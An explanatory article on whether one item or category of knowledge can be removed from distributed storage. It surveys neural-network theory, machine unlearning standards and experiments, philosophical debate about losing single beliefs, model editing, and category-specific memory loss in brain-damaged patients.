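# Selective removal of knowledge from distributed representations

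## What do distributed storage and selective removal mean?

Selective removal of knowledge means removing one piece or category of knowledge from a system that has learned many things, while leaving the rest unchanged. The system may be a brain altered by a stroke or infection, where no one chooses the target, or an artificial neural network that engineers alter deliberately. Removing a record from a filing cabinet is easy because each record has its own sheet of paper. Artificial networks mostly store many items in the same units and connections, an arrangement called distributed representation, and many neuroscientists think brains do the same. It is unclear whether one item can be removed from such a store without affecting others, or what would count as removing it.

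Neuropsychologists first encountered the problem in patients who seemed to have lost their knowledge of one kind of thing. Companies that train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, now face it too. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list privacy law, copyright disputes and safety policy among the reasons people ask for a model to "forget" something. They also complain that the field uses the word "unlearning" for several quite different goals.

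### Local and distributed codes

A neural network consists of units, simple elements loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit has an activation, a number for how strongly it is currently responding. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that determines how much activity in one unit raises or lowers the activation of the other. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, modelled human memory this way. In their model, patterns of activation come and go, but an experience leaves behind changes to the weights.

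The simplest way to represent things in such a network is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, a founding text of the approach, call this a local representation. In a distributed one, each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items. Suppose four units, each either on (1) or off (0), have to stand for four things:

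| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| cat | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| spoon | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| hammer | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

Destroying the leftmost unit removes only dog under the local code. Under the distributed code, it reduces dog to 0 1 0 0, which fits spoon as well as dog, and cat to 0 0 1 0, which fits hammer as well as cat. The patterns for spoon and hammer don't change. Destroying any one unit can't remove dog alone, because both of dog's units are also used to represent something else.

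The leftmost unit is on for both animals and the rightmost for both tools, while each of the two middle units is on for a pair of items with nothing in common. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes these two ways of spreading an item over units. In the first, which Olah calls composition, units stand for recurring properties, such as green or square, and an item is a combination of them. In the second, a dense code, a unit has no meaning by itself. Four on/off units have sixteen possible states, enough to represent sixteen coloured shapes, and no unit has to correspond to a colour or a shape. An experimenter can therefore target green under composition by disabling its unit, although this will affect every green item, but can't do the same in a dense code because no unit stands for green.

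To simulate the damage, Hinton and his co-authors trained a network to map 20 three-letter words to 20 arbitrary meanings through 20 middle units, each of which helped represent many words. When they removed one middle unit, the error rate typically rose a little for several words, and no single word was lost. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

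Shared weights let a network generalise automatically. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes also alter its predictions about gorillas, because its patterns for the two animals overlap. Hinton and colleagues point out that the same effect is called interference when it does harm. A designer can eliminate interference by giving items patterns that do not overlap, but this also eliminates the automatic generalisation.

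A distributed code also doesn't have to extend over a whole brain. The same authors expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed codes inside each, which they describe as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Damage to one module could then destroy much of one kind of knowledge, even though no item in the module was stored in its own separate location.

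### Two kinds of superposition

Researchers use the term superposition when several items share the same resources. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made superposition the defining feature of distribution in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation*. According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*, his 1991 account covered both different patterns of activity over one set of units and different associations in one set of weights. It also treated superposition as a matter of degree, since some resources may serve only some of the items. Removing an item from shared weights raises different problems than removing it from shared activations.

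If three experiences change the weight of one connection by +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2, the weight ends up 0.4 higher, and nobody can tell from the weight which experiences changed it. McClelland and Rumelhart describe all memory traces as superimposed in this way, with each trace spread over many connections and each connection taking part in many traces. A memory that is not in use therefore has no location. Hinton and colleagues even write that inactive patterns do not exist anywhere; the network re-creates them when a cue arrives.

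Superposition in the activations concerns how much a layer of units can represent at one time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) asked how a layer could represent more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a picture. The network represents it as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of relative activations across the units, whose size scales with the strength of the feature. With two units, one can draw each direction as an arrow on a flat sheet. Two features whose arrows are at right angles do not interfere with each other, but a third will interfere with at least one of them.

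One of their networks was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover all five. When the features were always present, it learned only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

An ideal pentagon shows why it helps for features to be sparse, that is, rarely present. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the readings along the five arrows in order are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtract 0.31 from each and turn negative results into zero, as the last stage of such a network can do, and only feature 1 remains. If features 1 and 3 occur together, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the same filtering, the output wrongly indicates feature 2 and omits the two features that are present. When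 every feature is rare, such collisions are even rarer, and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses. The filter is essential, since a version of the network without it never stored more features than it had dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how far to generalise from their toy networks to real ones, but a layer does have room for superposition. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many units a layer needs for *m* features if at most *k* are active at once. If the features can be read from the activations by any method, a number of units proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough, a result they take from earlier work on compressed sensing. If each feature must be readable as a simple weighted sum of the activations, they proved that *k*² log *m* is enough and that the layer needs very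 nearly that many. Since both numbers grow only logarithmically with *m*, a modest increase in units makes room for vastly more features, provided *k* stays small.

The gap between the two figures matters for removal because a layer can hold information that a weighted sum cannot extract but a more powerful method could. Failing to find information with a weighted sum therefore does not show that the layer lacks it.

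### Lesion, ablation, editing and unlearning

A lesion in a patient is damage that destroys or disconnects tissue. Experimenters simulate this by deleting a network's units or connections or, as Hinton and colleagues also did, by adding random noise to its weights. In ablation, an investigator switches off chosen units, directions in the activations, or attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another) in an artificial network, leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and observes what the network can no longer do.

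Model editing changes a network's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, such as a named person's employer. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, from a trained network. The forget set is what engineers want to remove, and the retain set is what they want to keep.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of precisely specified training data. In their view, an edit only overwrites an answer, and training a model to say "I don't know" changes its policy on answering. A filter on a chatbot's inputs and outputs does not change the weights. Much of the literature calls all of these unlearning, so readers have good reason to ask what standard a claimed success met.

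### Three standards of removal

The weakest standard for removal is an output standard, which is met when the patient or the network no longer produces the item when asked. Yoon and colleagues find that most evaluations of unlearning in language models use this standard, scoring a model on its failure to give the reference answers to a set of questions. A model that refuses every question would pass. Knowledge that no longer shows in the output but is still present in the network has been suppressed.

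Under a recovery standard, information counts as removed only if nobody can read it out of the network's interior or easily restore it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show how this differs from silencing an output in a small experiment in *Hidden, Not Deleted*. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent 16 features in four dimensions, with two of the features, A and B, pointing in opposite directions. They then trained the network to suppress its output for B while holding the compressed representation fixed.

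Samanta and colleagues measured what was left of B with a score that runs from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for perfect discrimination between inputs with B and inputs without it. Suppression lowered the score from 0.853 to 0.504. Restoring a single number, the bias that sets the threshold of B's output, raised it to 0.820. They acknowledge that some recovery of this kind was likely because the representation was fixed. When they let the representation change along with the output, restoring the bias gave a score of only 0.501, and a simple probe (a separately trained predictor that detects B from the compressed code) did hardly better than chance. More flexible predictors still found traces of B. They conclude that neither a failed probe nor a suppressed output proves that B is absent.

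Larger networks can also stop expressing knowledge that they still store. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and, for most of them, recovered much of the supposedly unlearned information by steering the activations in intermediate layers.

Judging removal by how easily knowledge can be recovered also requires a baseline, since a network with enough capacity can learn almost anything again from scratch. The 1986 simulation suggests comparing relearning with the original learning from the same accuracy. After noise in the connections had cut its accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent, the network relearned much faster than it had first learned from 64.3 per cent. When Hinton and colleagues left a few words out of the retraining, performance on those words also improved substantially, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the other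 words. Every weight helped to encode every word, so repairing the weights for some words repaired them for the rest. By the recovery standard, the noise had removed rather little.

The strictest standard is the retraining standard, which requires the network to match one that never learned the item. For artificial networks, engineers can in principle build this retrained reference by training a new model from scratch without the forget set. Training involves chance, so Yoon and colleagues' definition compares two distributions of possible models. If *U* is the distribution that the unlearning procedure produces and *R* is the distribution that training on the retain set alone produces, exact unlearning requires *U* = *R*. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between them, measured in either weights or behaviour, stay below some tolerance.

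No such comparison is possible for a patient, because nobody can raise the same person again without exposure to cats. A network retrained without the forget set may still work out some of the answers from its other training data. It would then meet the retraining standard but fail the output standard, so the ordering from weak to strong is only rough. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar three-level scale, with a more lenient middle level at which the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. None of the methods it reviewed reached the top level.

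The problem is whether one item or category can meet a stated standard of removal while the others remain as they were, when a brain or network holds many items in shared units and weights. That depends on whether the store contains a separate item to remove, whether any intervention could remove it, and whether current methods do. These questions can have different answers, even for the single weight that rose by 0.4. Its final value contains no separate trace of the second experience, yet someone could still reverse that experience's change of −0.1 if they had recorded it at the time, though without the record they would have to guess.

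## Can a distributed network lose exactly one belief?

People talk as though they could lose their beliefs one at a time. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. They use the example to illustrate propositional modularity, their name for what everyday psychology assumes about beliefs. On this view, beliefs have meanings, help to cause other beliefs and actions, and are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose one by itself.

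Propositional modularity allows beliefs to depend on each other. Someone who had never heard of cars or refrigerators couldn't believe that the car keys were in the refrigerator. But according to common sense, a person with that background can gain or lose this belief while their other beliefs stay the same.

People also ordinarily assume that a belief someone holds can affect their reasoning on one occasion and not on another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and most people would think there is a fact about which one he used.

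Many older models of memory work this way. In a semantic network, a design from around 1970, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node and its links without changing anything else.

### Sixteen sentences in 73 numbers

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network that has no such nodes. Their Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units, and one output unit. Each sentence enters as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false". Training used ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", and stopped when every true sentence produced an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1.

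A network of this shape has 68 weights and five biases (adjustable thresholds), so all its knowledge about animals is stored in 73 numbers. It uses many of them at once to answer a question about dogs' fur, and it uses the same numbers to answer questions about fins and fleas. The philosophers could not find any part of the network that represented a single sentence.

They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, anyone could point to the extra node that represented the new sentence. Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences was recognizable as the added sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as common sense conceives of them do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things,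 does not exist. They left open whether human memory does work like this.

The published input codes show that one belief in Network B is stored partly in weights of its own. The code for "eggs" switches on two input units that are off in all sixteen other sentences, so the eight weights leading from those units have no effect on the other sixteen answers. An engineer could reset these weights so that "Fish have eggs" produces exactly the same hidden activity as "Fish have fleas", which the network classifies as false. Network B would then lose the added belief, and its other sixteen outputs would stay identical. Its answers about whether dogs or cats have eggs, which were not part of its training, would probably change.

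This exception is narrow. The eight weights do not store the sentence on their own, because the answer also depends on shared weights later in the network. The method also works only if the sentence contains a word that occurs nowhere else in the training data. "Dogs have fur" has no such weights to remove, since other sentences use all of its input units.

Even so, an engineer could change only the answer to "Dogs have fur" by adding a fifth hidden unit. The unit would have positive weights from the eight input units that this sentence switches on, negative weights from the eight that it leaves off, and a threshold so high that only this exact code activates it. A strong negative connection from the unit to the output would then turn "true" into "false" for this sentence and leave the other answers almost unchanged. An engineer can always patch a network with on/off inputs this way. But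 the original 73 numbers would still be in place, so deleting the fifth unit would restore the belief. The patch therefore meets the output standard but fails the recovery standard. Changing exactly one answer is easy, and the difficulty lies in meeting people's other expectations of a removal.

### A belief that nobody taught

Network A's training data included "Dogs have legs" but no sentence about the legs of cats. When Ramsey and colleagues gave it the code for "Cats have legs", it output "true". It classified "Cats have scales", which was also absent from its training data, as false. They report these results to show that such networks can generalise, but the results also show how hard it can be to define removal.

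Network A was never trained on "Cats have legs", so there is no training sentence to delete. The removal is therefore already complete by the retraining standard, but nothing has been removed by the output standard, because the network still outputs that cats have legs.

The network inferred that cats have legs without being taught it, so retraining a network without that belief would mean withholding other sentences, and it isn't obvious which. All eight input units that are on for "Cats have legs" are also on for "Cats have fleas", which the network had learned was true. This overlap can't fully explain the belief, because every unit that is on for "Cats have scales" is also on for "Cats have paws", yet the network gave opposite answers to those two. It had learned that dogs have legs and don't have scales, and it presumably carried this over to cats. The belief therefore seems to rest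 on several taught sentences together. An engineer who wants to remove it can either remove some of those sentences too or leave a network that treats cats as an exception without any basis in its training.

Henry, too, loses more than one belief in a version of the case that Egan (1995) considers in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. When he forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. We ordinarily count these as different beliefs, so Egan doubts that anyone ever loses strictly one. The common-sense standard therefore has to allow someone to lose a belief along with any others that depended only on it.

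Storing each belief separately doesn't solve this either. As Egan points out, a mind that stored each belief as an inner sentence would not have enough sentences for everything a person believes. Defenders of such models therefore distinguish core beliefs, which have a stored sentence, from derivative ones, which do not. Removing a derivative belief from such a mind is as awkward as removing it from Network A, because there is no stored sentence to delete.

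### Does a belief need a part of its own?

Critics of the argument suggested that the networks might store sentences separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor, for example, can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, so that someone reading through the memory would have trouble finding it. A person who understood the system could still erase that sentence and leave the rest of the text alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument to rule this out for their networks, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their case. They reply that the critics have to show that such a code is likely. That was a fair reply in 1990, but it makes their claim that the networks contain no separate items provisional.

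They did reject two candidates for what a belief could be in the network. The first is the pattern of values that Network A's four hidden units settle into when it receives "Dogs have fur". That pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The second is the network's tendency to produce the pattern when asked. It lasts, but every such tendency depends on the same weights. They could make no sense of one tendency being active in an inference while another was idle, as Clouseau's belief about the hotel might be.

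Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, dispute this last step. As they read it, the argument assumes that when a set of units and connections is active, every representation encoded in that set must be active too. They offer a concrete counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single distributed representation. Ramsey replied that none of the model's features is both truly discrete and truly distributed.

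The same complaint could be made about the eight weights in Network B, which can alter one answer only because no other sentence uses them. The complaint is reasonable unless it takes "distributed" to mean that no change could ever affect one item alone. That definition rules out every counterexample, so the argument would no longer describe actual networks. If "distributed" instead means that items share units and weights, only testing can show whether a particular network can lose one item.

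Egan's own objection doesn't depend on any special network. Geneticists treat the gene for sickle cell anaemia as a single thing with its own effects, even though its complicated chemical structure may have no special role in biochemistry. In the same way, a belief could be a single thing for psychology without being a single part of a network. Egan adds that adjusting a distributed network's weights and biases can change what it represents, although it may be far from obvious which adjustment would change a particular proposition.

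Ramsey and colleagues give good reason to think that no part of Network A is the belief that dogs have fur. But some change to the 73 numbers might still remove the belief, because the change could be spread thinly over all of them. For example, when a network stores items as a sum in shared weights, subtracting one item means altering nearly every weight by the right amount. The philosophers' argument therefore counts only against finding a part to cut out, not against finding a change that removes the belief.

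The philosopher Andy Clark proposed an account of how beliefs cause actions that doesn't refer to parts. As Stich explains it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without the belief. A man who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called if he hadn't believed there was a crash, but he would have called whether or not he believed that cats have fur. Stich objects that this account fails when another belief could have led to the same result. Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion.

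The objection is a good one, and it also applies to tests of removal. If a network still reaches a conclusion after an engineer has removed one of the beliefs behind it, the removal may have worked perfectly, because other knowledge can support the same conclusion. Clark's test also needs an account of what the agent would be like without the belief, including which other beliefs would disappear along with it. That is the very thing an engineer needs to know before starting. (By the time of this exchange, Stich had also come to doubt the final step of the 1990 argument, from "common sense is badly wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs".)

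Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a network can have beliefs, or something close enough to them, without an architecture built around them. Beliefs it isn't currently using would be encoded in its weights. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a system that reads a network's internal states and lists its beliefs and goals over time. Comparing the system's output before and after an intervention would be the natural way to check that the intervention had removed only one belief.

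A complete log isn't feasible, however, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the list would never end. Chalmers suggests logging only active or important beliefs, but present methods cover much less than that. Causal tracing, which looks for the activations that matter most to a particular answer, handles one fact at a time, and someone has to choose that fact beforehand. Sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a network's activity as a short list of active features, identify concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge far more readily than whole propositions. An engineer can therefore test a sample of the beliefs meant to survive, but can't yet certify that all of them did.

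### What should be left afterwards?

Even an engineer who could change the weights in any way would still have to decide what the network should believe afterwards. For example, suppose Henry believes that his keys are in the refrigerator and that the refrigerator is in the kitchen, so he believes that his keys are in the kitchen. If a surgeon removed only the last belief, Henry would infer it again within seconds from the other two. The surgeon would have to remove one of those as well, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

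Philosophers call the general problem belief revision. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that anyone who edits a language model faces this unsolved problem. Under the classical theory, from 1985, an agent should keep its beliefs consistent and, when it must give some up, give up those that explain and inform least. Philosophers have proposed many rules for choosing those beliefs but have not agreed on one.

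Hase and colleagues consider the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, so an engineer who edits this claim into a model can't say what probability the model should then assign to Obama being American. Denying a fact raises a similar problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister could live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer one of them.

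Removing a fact is slightly different from denying it, since the model should end up favoring neither the fact nor its denial. In Network A, that might mean an output near 0.5. But a language model that no longer encodes where the prime minister lives would still have been trained on thousands of news reports about people arriving at Number 10. It may infer the fact again from those reports. To prevent this, the engineer has to damage its ability to reason about that one address.

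What a model should conclude also depends on its other beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. Someone has examined every object in the world except one, and every raven so far has been black. If the last object is a green apple, this person can be certain that all ravens are black. For someone with billions of objects left to examine, the same apple is almost no evidence. Two reasonable agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, so nobody can call an edited model's conclusions unreasonable without knowing its background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that had checked those beliefs.

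It is unclear whether a language model should be consistent. Deleting one fact and leaving its consequences in place is correct if the model resembles a database, whose engineers are responsible for any contradictions, but a mistake if it resembles a person with opinions. The model may also be more like an actor who can speak for many authors, in which case an edit might change the views of only some of them. Hase and colleagues think current models partly resemble all three, in proportions that nobody knows.

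They are fairly optimistic that a suitable change exists, but much less hopeful that present methods would find it. If a model can hold coherent beliefs at all, then some setting of its weights should correspond to the coherent beliefs it would have after the revision. This is a plausibility argument, and it assumes the coherence that many people doubt. Present methods usually train the model for a few steps on a sentence or two, and neither its original training nor its later training on human feedback gave it practice at revising beliefs when the world changes.

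They tested this in an artificial world where the right revision was known. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, an online database of facts, after adding dependencies between the facts so that, for instance, where a person had studied made some occupations more likely. A statistical model fitted to the same sentences gave the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these targets. Most facts about the real world have no known targets of this kind, but here the experimenters had set them, so the fault lay with the editing or the model.

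### Letting retraining decide

Engineers who work on unlearning can leave these decisions to the training procedure by adopting the retraining standard. They can then run an experiment instead of debating rational belief. The standard works best when the request concerns particular data, such as one customer's photographs. For a belief such as "Cats have legs", somebody still has to decide which data to withhold.

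The experiment can also have a surprising result. One might expect a network trained on less data to know a little less and otherwise to resemble the original. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that it can instead learn something that the original never knew. (Sebastian Stich, the computer scientist, is not the philosopher Stephen Stich.)

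The proof uses an invented classification task with two clues. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1. The easy clue, or shortcut, is a number *s* that always equals *c* times the label, for some fixed positive *c*. The harder clue is a pair of numbers, each positive or negative. In the retain set, the label is +1 when their signs match and −1 when they differ. In the forget set, this rule is reversed. Deciding whether two signs match is a version of the XOR problem, the standard example of a rule that no weighted sum can compute.

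The sizes of the numbers make the harder clue useless in the full data. Let *ε* be the forget set's share of the data. The product of the two numbers in a pair is *εy* in the retain set and −(1 − *ε*)*y* in the forget set. If the forget set is 1 per cent of the data, 99 per cent of the examples support the matching rule with strength 0.01 and 1 per cent oppose it with strength 0.99, so the average is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

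The network that learns this task computes

*f* = *as* + ½(*u*·*z*)² − ½(*v*·*z*)²

where *z* is the pair of numbers and training adjusts the number *a* and the two vectors *u* and *v*. The vectors start out equal, so the two squared terms cancel. While the forget set is present, the opposing pulls on *u* and *v* cancel as well, and the vectors never move. Only *a* grows, and the network relies on the shortcut for ever.

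Without the forget set, nothing balances the pull towards the matching rule, so the vectors *u* and *v* begin to separate. All learning slows down as the network becomes more confident, but the further the vectors have moved, the faster they move compared with *a*. If *G* measures how far this process has gone, *a* grows in proportion to *G*, while the matching rule's contribution to the output grows like sinh(2*G*), which is eventually exponential. The matching rule therefore overtakes the shortcut, even though it starts far behind.

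Theorem 4.1 in Dolgova and colleagues describes the outcome using feature strength, which is how much the network's internal responses vary along a feature's direction. In the network trained on everything, the strength of the matching feature is exactly zero at every moment. In the retrained network, the shortcut's strength becomes negligible compared with that of the matching feature. The result holds for any *ε* between 0 and ½, so the deleted share can be arbitrarily small.

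The same formulas imply that the retrained network does worse than guessing on the deleted examples. It applies the matching rule to them, but they follow the opposite rule, so with enough training it misclassifies them all with high confidence. A network can therefore make confident predictions about data it was not trained on.

In this task, nobody can remove one thing, leave the rest unchanged, and also match the retrained reference, because the reference solves the problem in a new way. Engineers have to choose between leaving the rest unchanged and matching the reference. A customer who wants the company to act as though it had never held her data has a reason to ask for a match to the reference. Someone who wants a chatbot to lose one dangerous recipe is asking for the rest to stay unchanged.

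The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Dolgova and colleagues chose the data so that the two groups cancel exactly, and a new data set must be built for each value of *ε*. With *ε* at 1 per cent, each deleted example carries 99 times as much of the harder clue as a retained one. Ordinary data sets are not so precisely balanced, and Dolgova and colleagues say that some deletions may leave the learned features essentially unchanged.

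They also analysed some common unlearning methods on the same task. Training on the forget set with random labels leaves the shortcut stronger than the matching feature by a factor that tends to (1 − *ε*)/2*ε*, or 49.5 when *ε* is 1 per cent. Adding further training on the retain set does not change that limit. Gradient ascent, which increases the network's error on the forget set, reaches the reference's balance of features, but the time it takes can be arbitrarily close to that of retraining from scratch. Weights that match the reference exist, since the retrained network has them, so the difficulty is finding them in much less time than retraining takes.

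### Eight methods against the reference

Two networks can also agree on every answer and still respond differently to further training. For example, one network might represent pictures 1 and 2 internally as (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another represents both as (1, 0). If each has a final layer that adds the two numbers, both networks give the answer 1 for both pictures. Suppose only the final layers are then trained, with one small step that raises the answer for picture 1 to 1.1. The answer for picture 2 stays at 1 in the first network but also rises to 1.1 in the second, because the second network represents both pictures identically.

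Dolgova and colleagues prove a general version of this. For each network, the inner products between its internal representations of every two inputs form a table. If the two networks' tables differ, there is some input for which a single training step on the final layer will break the agreement between their answers. Comparing present answers therefore can't establish that an unlearned network will go on behaving like a retrained one.

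To see how much this matters in practice, researchers trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training pictures in 100 classes, and deleted 20 of them using eight unlearning methods. They made 20 networks of each kind from different random starts. They then looked for features that recur across the retrained networks and measured how much of that set was missing from each unlearned group, on a scale from 0 (nothing missing) to 1. Finally, they froze each network's internal layers and trained a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower.

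| Networks | Accuracy on deleted classes (%) | Accuracy on retained training pictures (%) | Retrained features missing, on flower pictures | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.000 | 90.3 |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.050 | 89.7 |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8 | 100.0 | 0.079 | 85.6 |
| LTD | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.099 | 85.5 |
| SalUn | 0.9 | 94.9 | 0.134 | 80.4 |
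| Fine-tuning | 0.3 | 94.1 | 0.139 | 79.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 97.2 | 0.144 | 84.4 |
| AMUN | 2.1 | 93.7 | 0.151 | 78.0 |
| Random labels | 0.4 | 93.3 | 0.160 | 75.5 |

Seven of the eight methods stopped the network from recognising the deleted classes. All seven also did worse on flowers than the retrained networks, although the deletion did not target flowers. The random-label networks lost almost 15 percentage points. In general, groups that lacked more of the retrained networks' features did worse, but NegGrad+ did better than its missing features would suggest.

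Influence unlearning came closest to the reference on flowers because it barely changed the original network, which itself scored 89.7 per cent. After unlearning, the network still recognised every deleted class. A method that did nothing would therefore score well on a test for missing features alone. Dolgova and colleagues also count features that an unlearned group has and the retrained group lacks.

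Representation unlearning looks much worse when both kinds of mismatch are included, although it matched retraining best on the usual accuracy scores. On pictures from the deleted classes, its features were the furthest from the retrained ones. The experimenters then trained a new final layer with half of the deleted pictures put back and tested it on all the deleted pictures. Its accuracy was among the furthest from that of retrained networks given the same treatment.

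These are correlations, so the experimenters also changed the features directly. In the SalUn networks, adding the missing retrained features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a set of pet pictures, while adding random ones did not. This is good evidence that losing those features lowered the accuracy. The repair isn't practical because it requires features from retrained networks, and having those networks would make unlearning unnecessary.

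The pattern also appeared in a different kind of network after a much smaller deletion, 4.64 per cent of the training pictures, made up of sea creatures with blue borders and plants with green ones. On a set of house-number photographs, most methods left the features close to those of the original network. All of these networks classify images, and the deletions covered whole classes or thousands of pictures, so the experiments give little indication of what happens when someone deletes a single fact from a language model.

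The retrained network used as the reference also varies from one training run to the next, because training involves chance. Dolgova and colleagues compared networks in pairs with a standard measure of similarity. Retrained versions of their small image transformers, the networks in the table, were much alike. In the other design, ResNet-56, two retrained networks could differ so much that a network unlearned with AMUN was as close to one of them as the other was, or slightly closer. They therefore compared groups of 20 networks and kept only the features that recurred. The result still depends on the size of the groups and on how strict a match they required, but the broad differences between methods remained when they varied both.

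## Can brain damage remove one category of knowledge?

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, spent more than thirty years looking for where the brain stores memories. He trained rats to run mazes, removed parts of their cortex (the outer layer of the brain) and measured how much worse they performed. He concluded that the loss depended on how much cortex he had removed, not on which part, a principle known as mass action. The relationship was strongest for difficult tasks. In his 1929 results, the correlation between the extent of the damage and the impairment was 0.65 for a maze with three blind alleys and 0.30 for a maze with one.

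Lashley never found a separate trace of any memory. He wrote that he sometimes felt forced to conclude that "learning is just not possible", a remark quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*. His considered view by 1950, according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), was that memories are spread out within functional areas of the cortex. This is compatible with separate modules of the kind Hinton and colleagues expected, so damage to one area could still remove one kind of knowledge. If mass action applied to the whole brain, damage would instead make a person vaguer about everything at once.

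### Losing animals, losing objects

JBR, a 23-year-old electronics student, fell ill in January 1980 with herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain that damaged both of his temporal lobes. About six months later, Warrington and Shallice showed him 48 pictures of animals and plants and 48 of objects. He had to name each one or describe it well enough to show that he knew what it was. He identified 90 per cent of the objects and 6 per cent of the animals and plants (*Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, 1984).

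The problem affected spoken names as well as pictures. When the experimenters read the same names aloud and asked what they meant, JBR defined 79 per cent of the objects and 8 per cent of the living things. He defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but could only say "unusual" about an ostrich. SBY, a 48-year-old naval officer who had had the same illness, could describe a submarine but said a wasp was a "bird that flies".

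VER and YOT had the opposite difficulty after large strokes in the left hemisphere. Both had lost much of their language, so Warrington and her colleague Rosaleen McCarthy asked them to point to the picture that matched a spoken word. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, bring the scores of all four patients together:

| Patient and task | Living things correct (%) | Objects correct (%) |
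|---|---|---|
| JBR, identifying pictures | 6 | 90 |
| JBR, defining spoken words | 8 | 79 |
| SBY, identifying pictures | 0 | 75 |
| SBY, defining spoken words | 0 | 52 |
| VER, matching words to pictures | 86 (animals), 96 (flowers) | 63 |
| YOT, matching words to pictures | 86 (animals), 86 (flowers) | 67 |
| YOT, matching pictures to pictures | 100 (animals) | 69 |

JBR's deficit looks far more dramatic than VER's, but he also had a harder task. On a 1983 matching test with five pictures to choose from, he got 67 per cent of the animals and 98 per cent of the objects right, a gap about as large as VER's in the other direction.

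His 67 per cent also shows that he still knew something about animals, since guessing would have produced only 20 per cent. On the first test he had seemed to know almost none of the animals. Those in this test came from children's picture books, so they may have been easier, and he may have recovered a little between the tests.

### How clean are the losses?

All four patients in the 1984 report also had severe amnesia. JBR didn't know the date or where he was, and when Warrington and Shallice tested him on words and faces he had just seen, he recognised them no better than chance. Although his verbal IQ was a normal 102 and his grammar was intact, he had lost much more than his knowledge of living things.

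JBR also had trouble with some nonliving things. Warrington and Shallice asked him to define twelve words from each of 26 categories and gave the same words to a healthy man of similar age and occupation. JBR defined ten of the twelve items of clothing and did equally well with furniture, vehicles and body parts. He couldn't define any of the flowers, fruits, trees or vegetables. He also defined only two musical instruments, two kinds of cloth and one precious stone, while the healthy man defined twelve, eight and eight. JBR defined six animals, which was not reliably below what would be expected from his general vocabulary.

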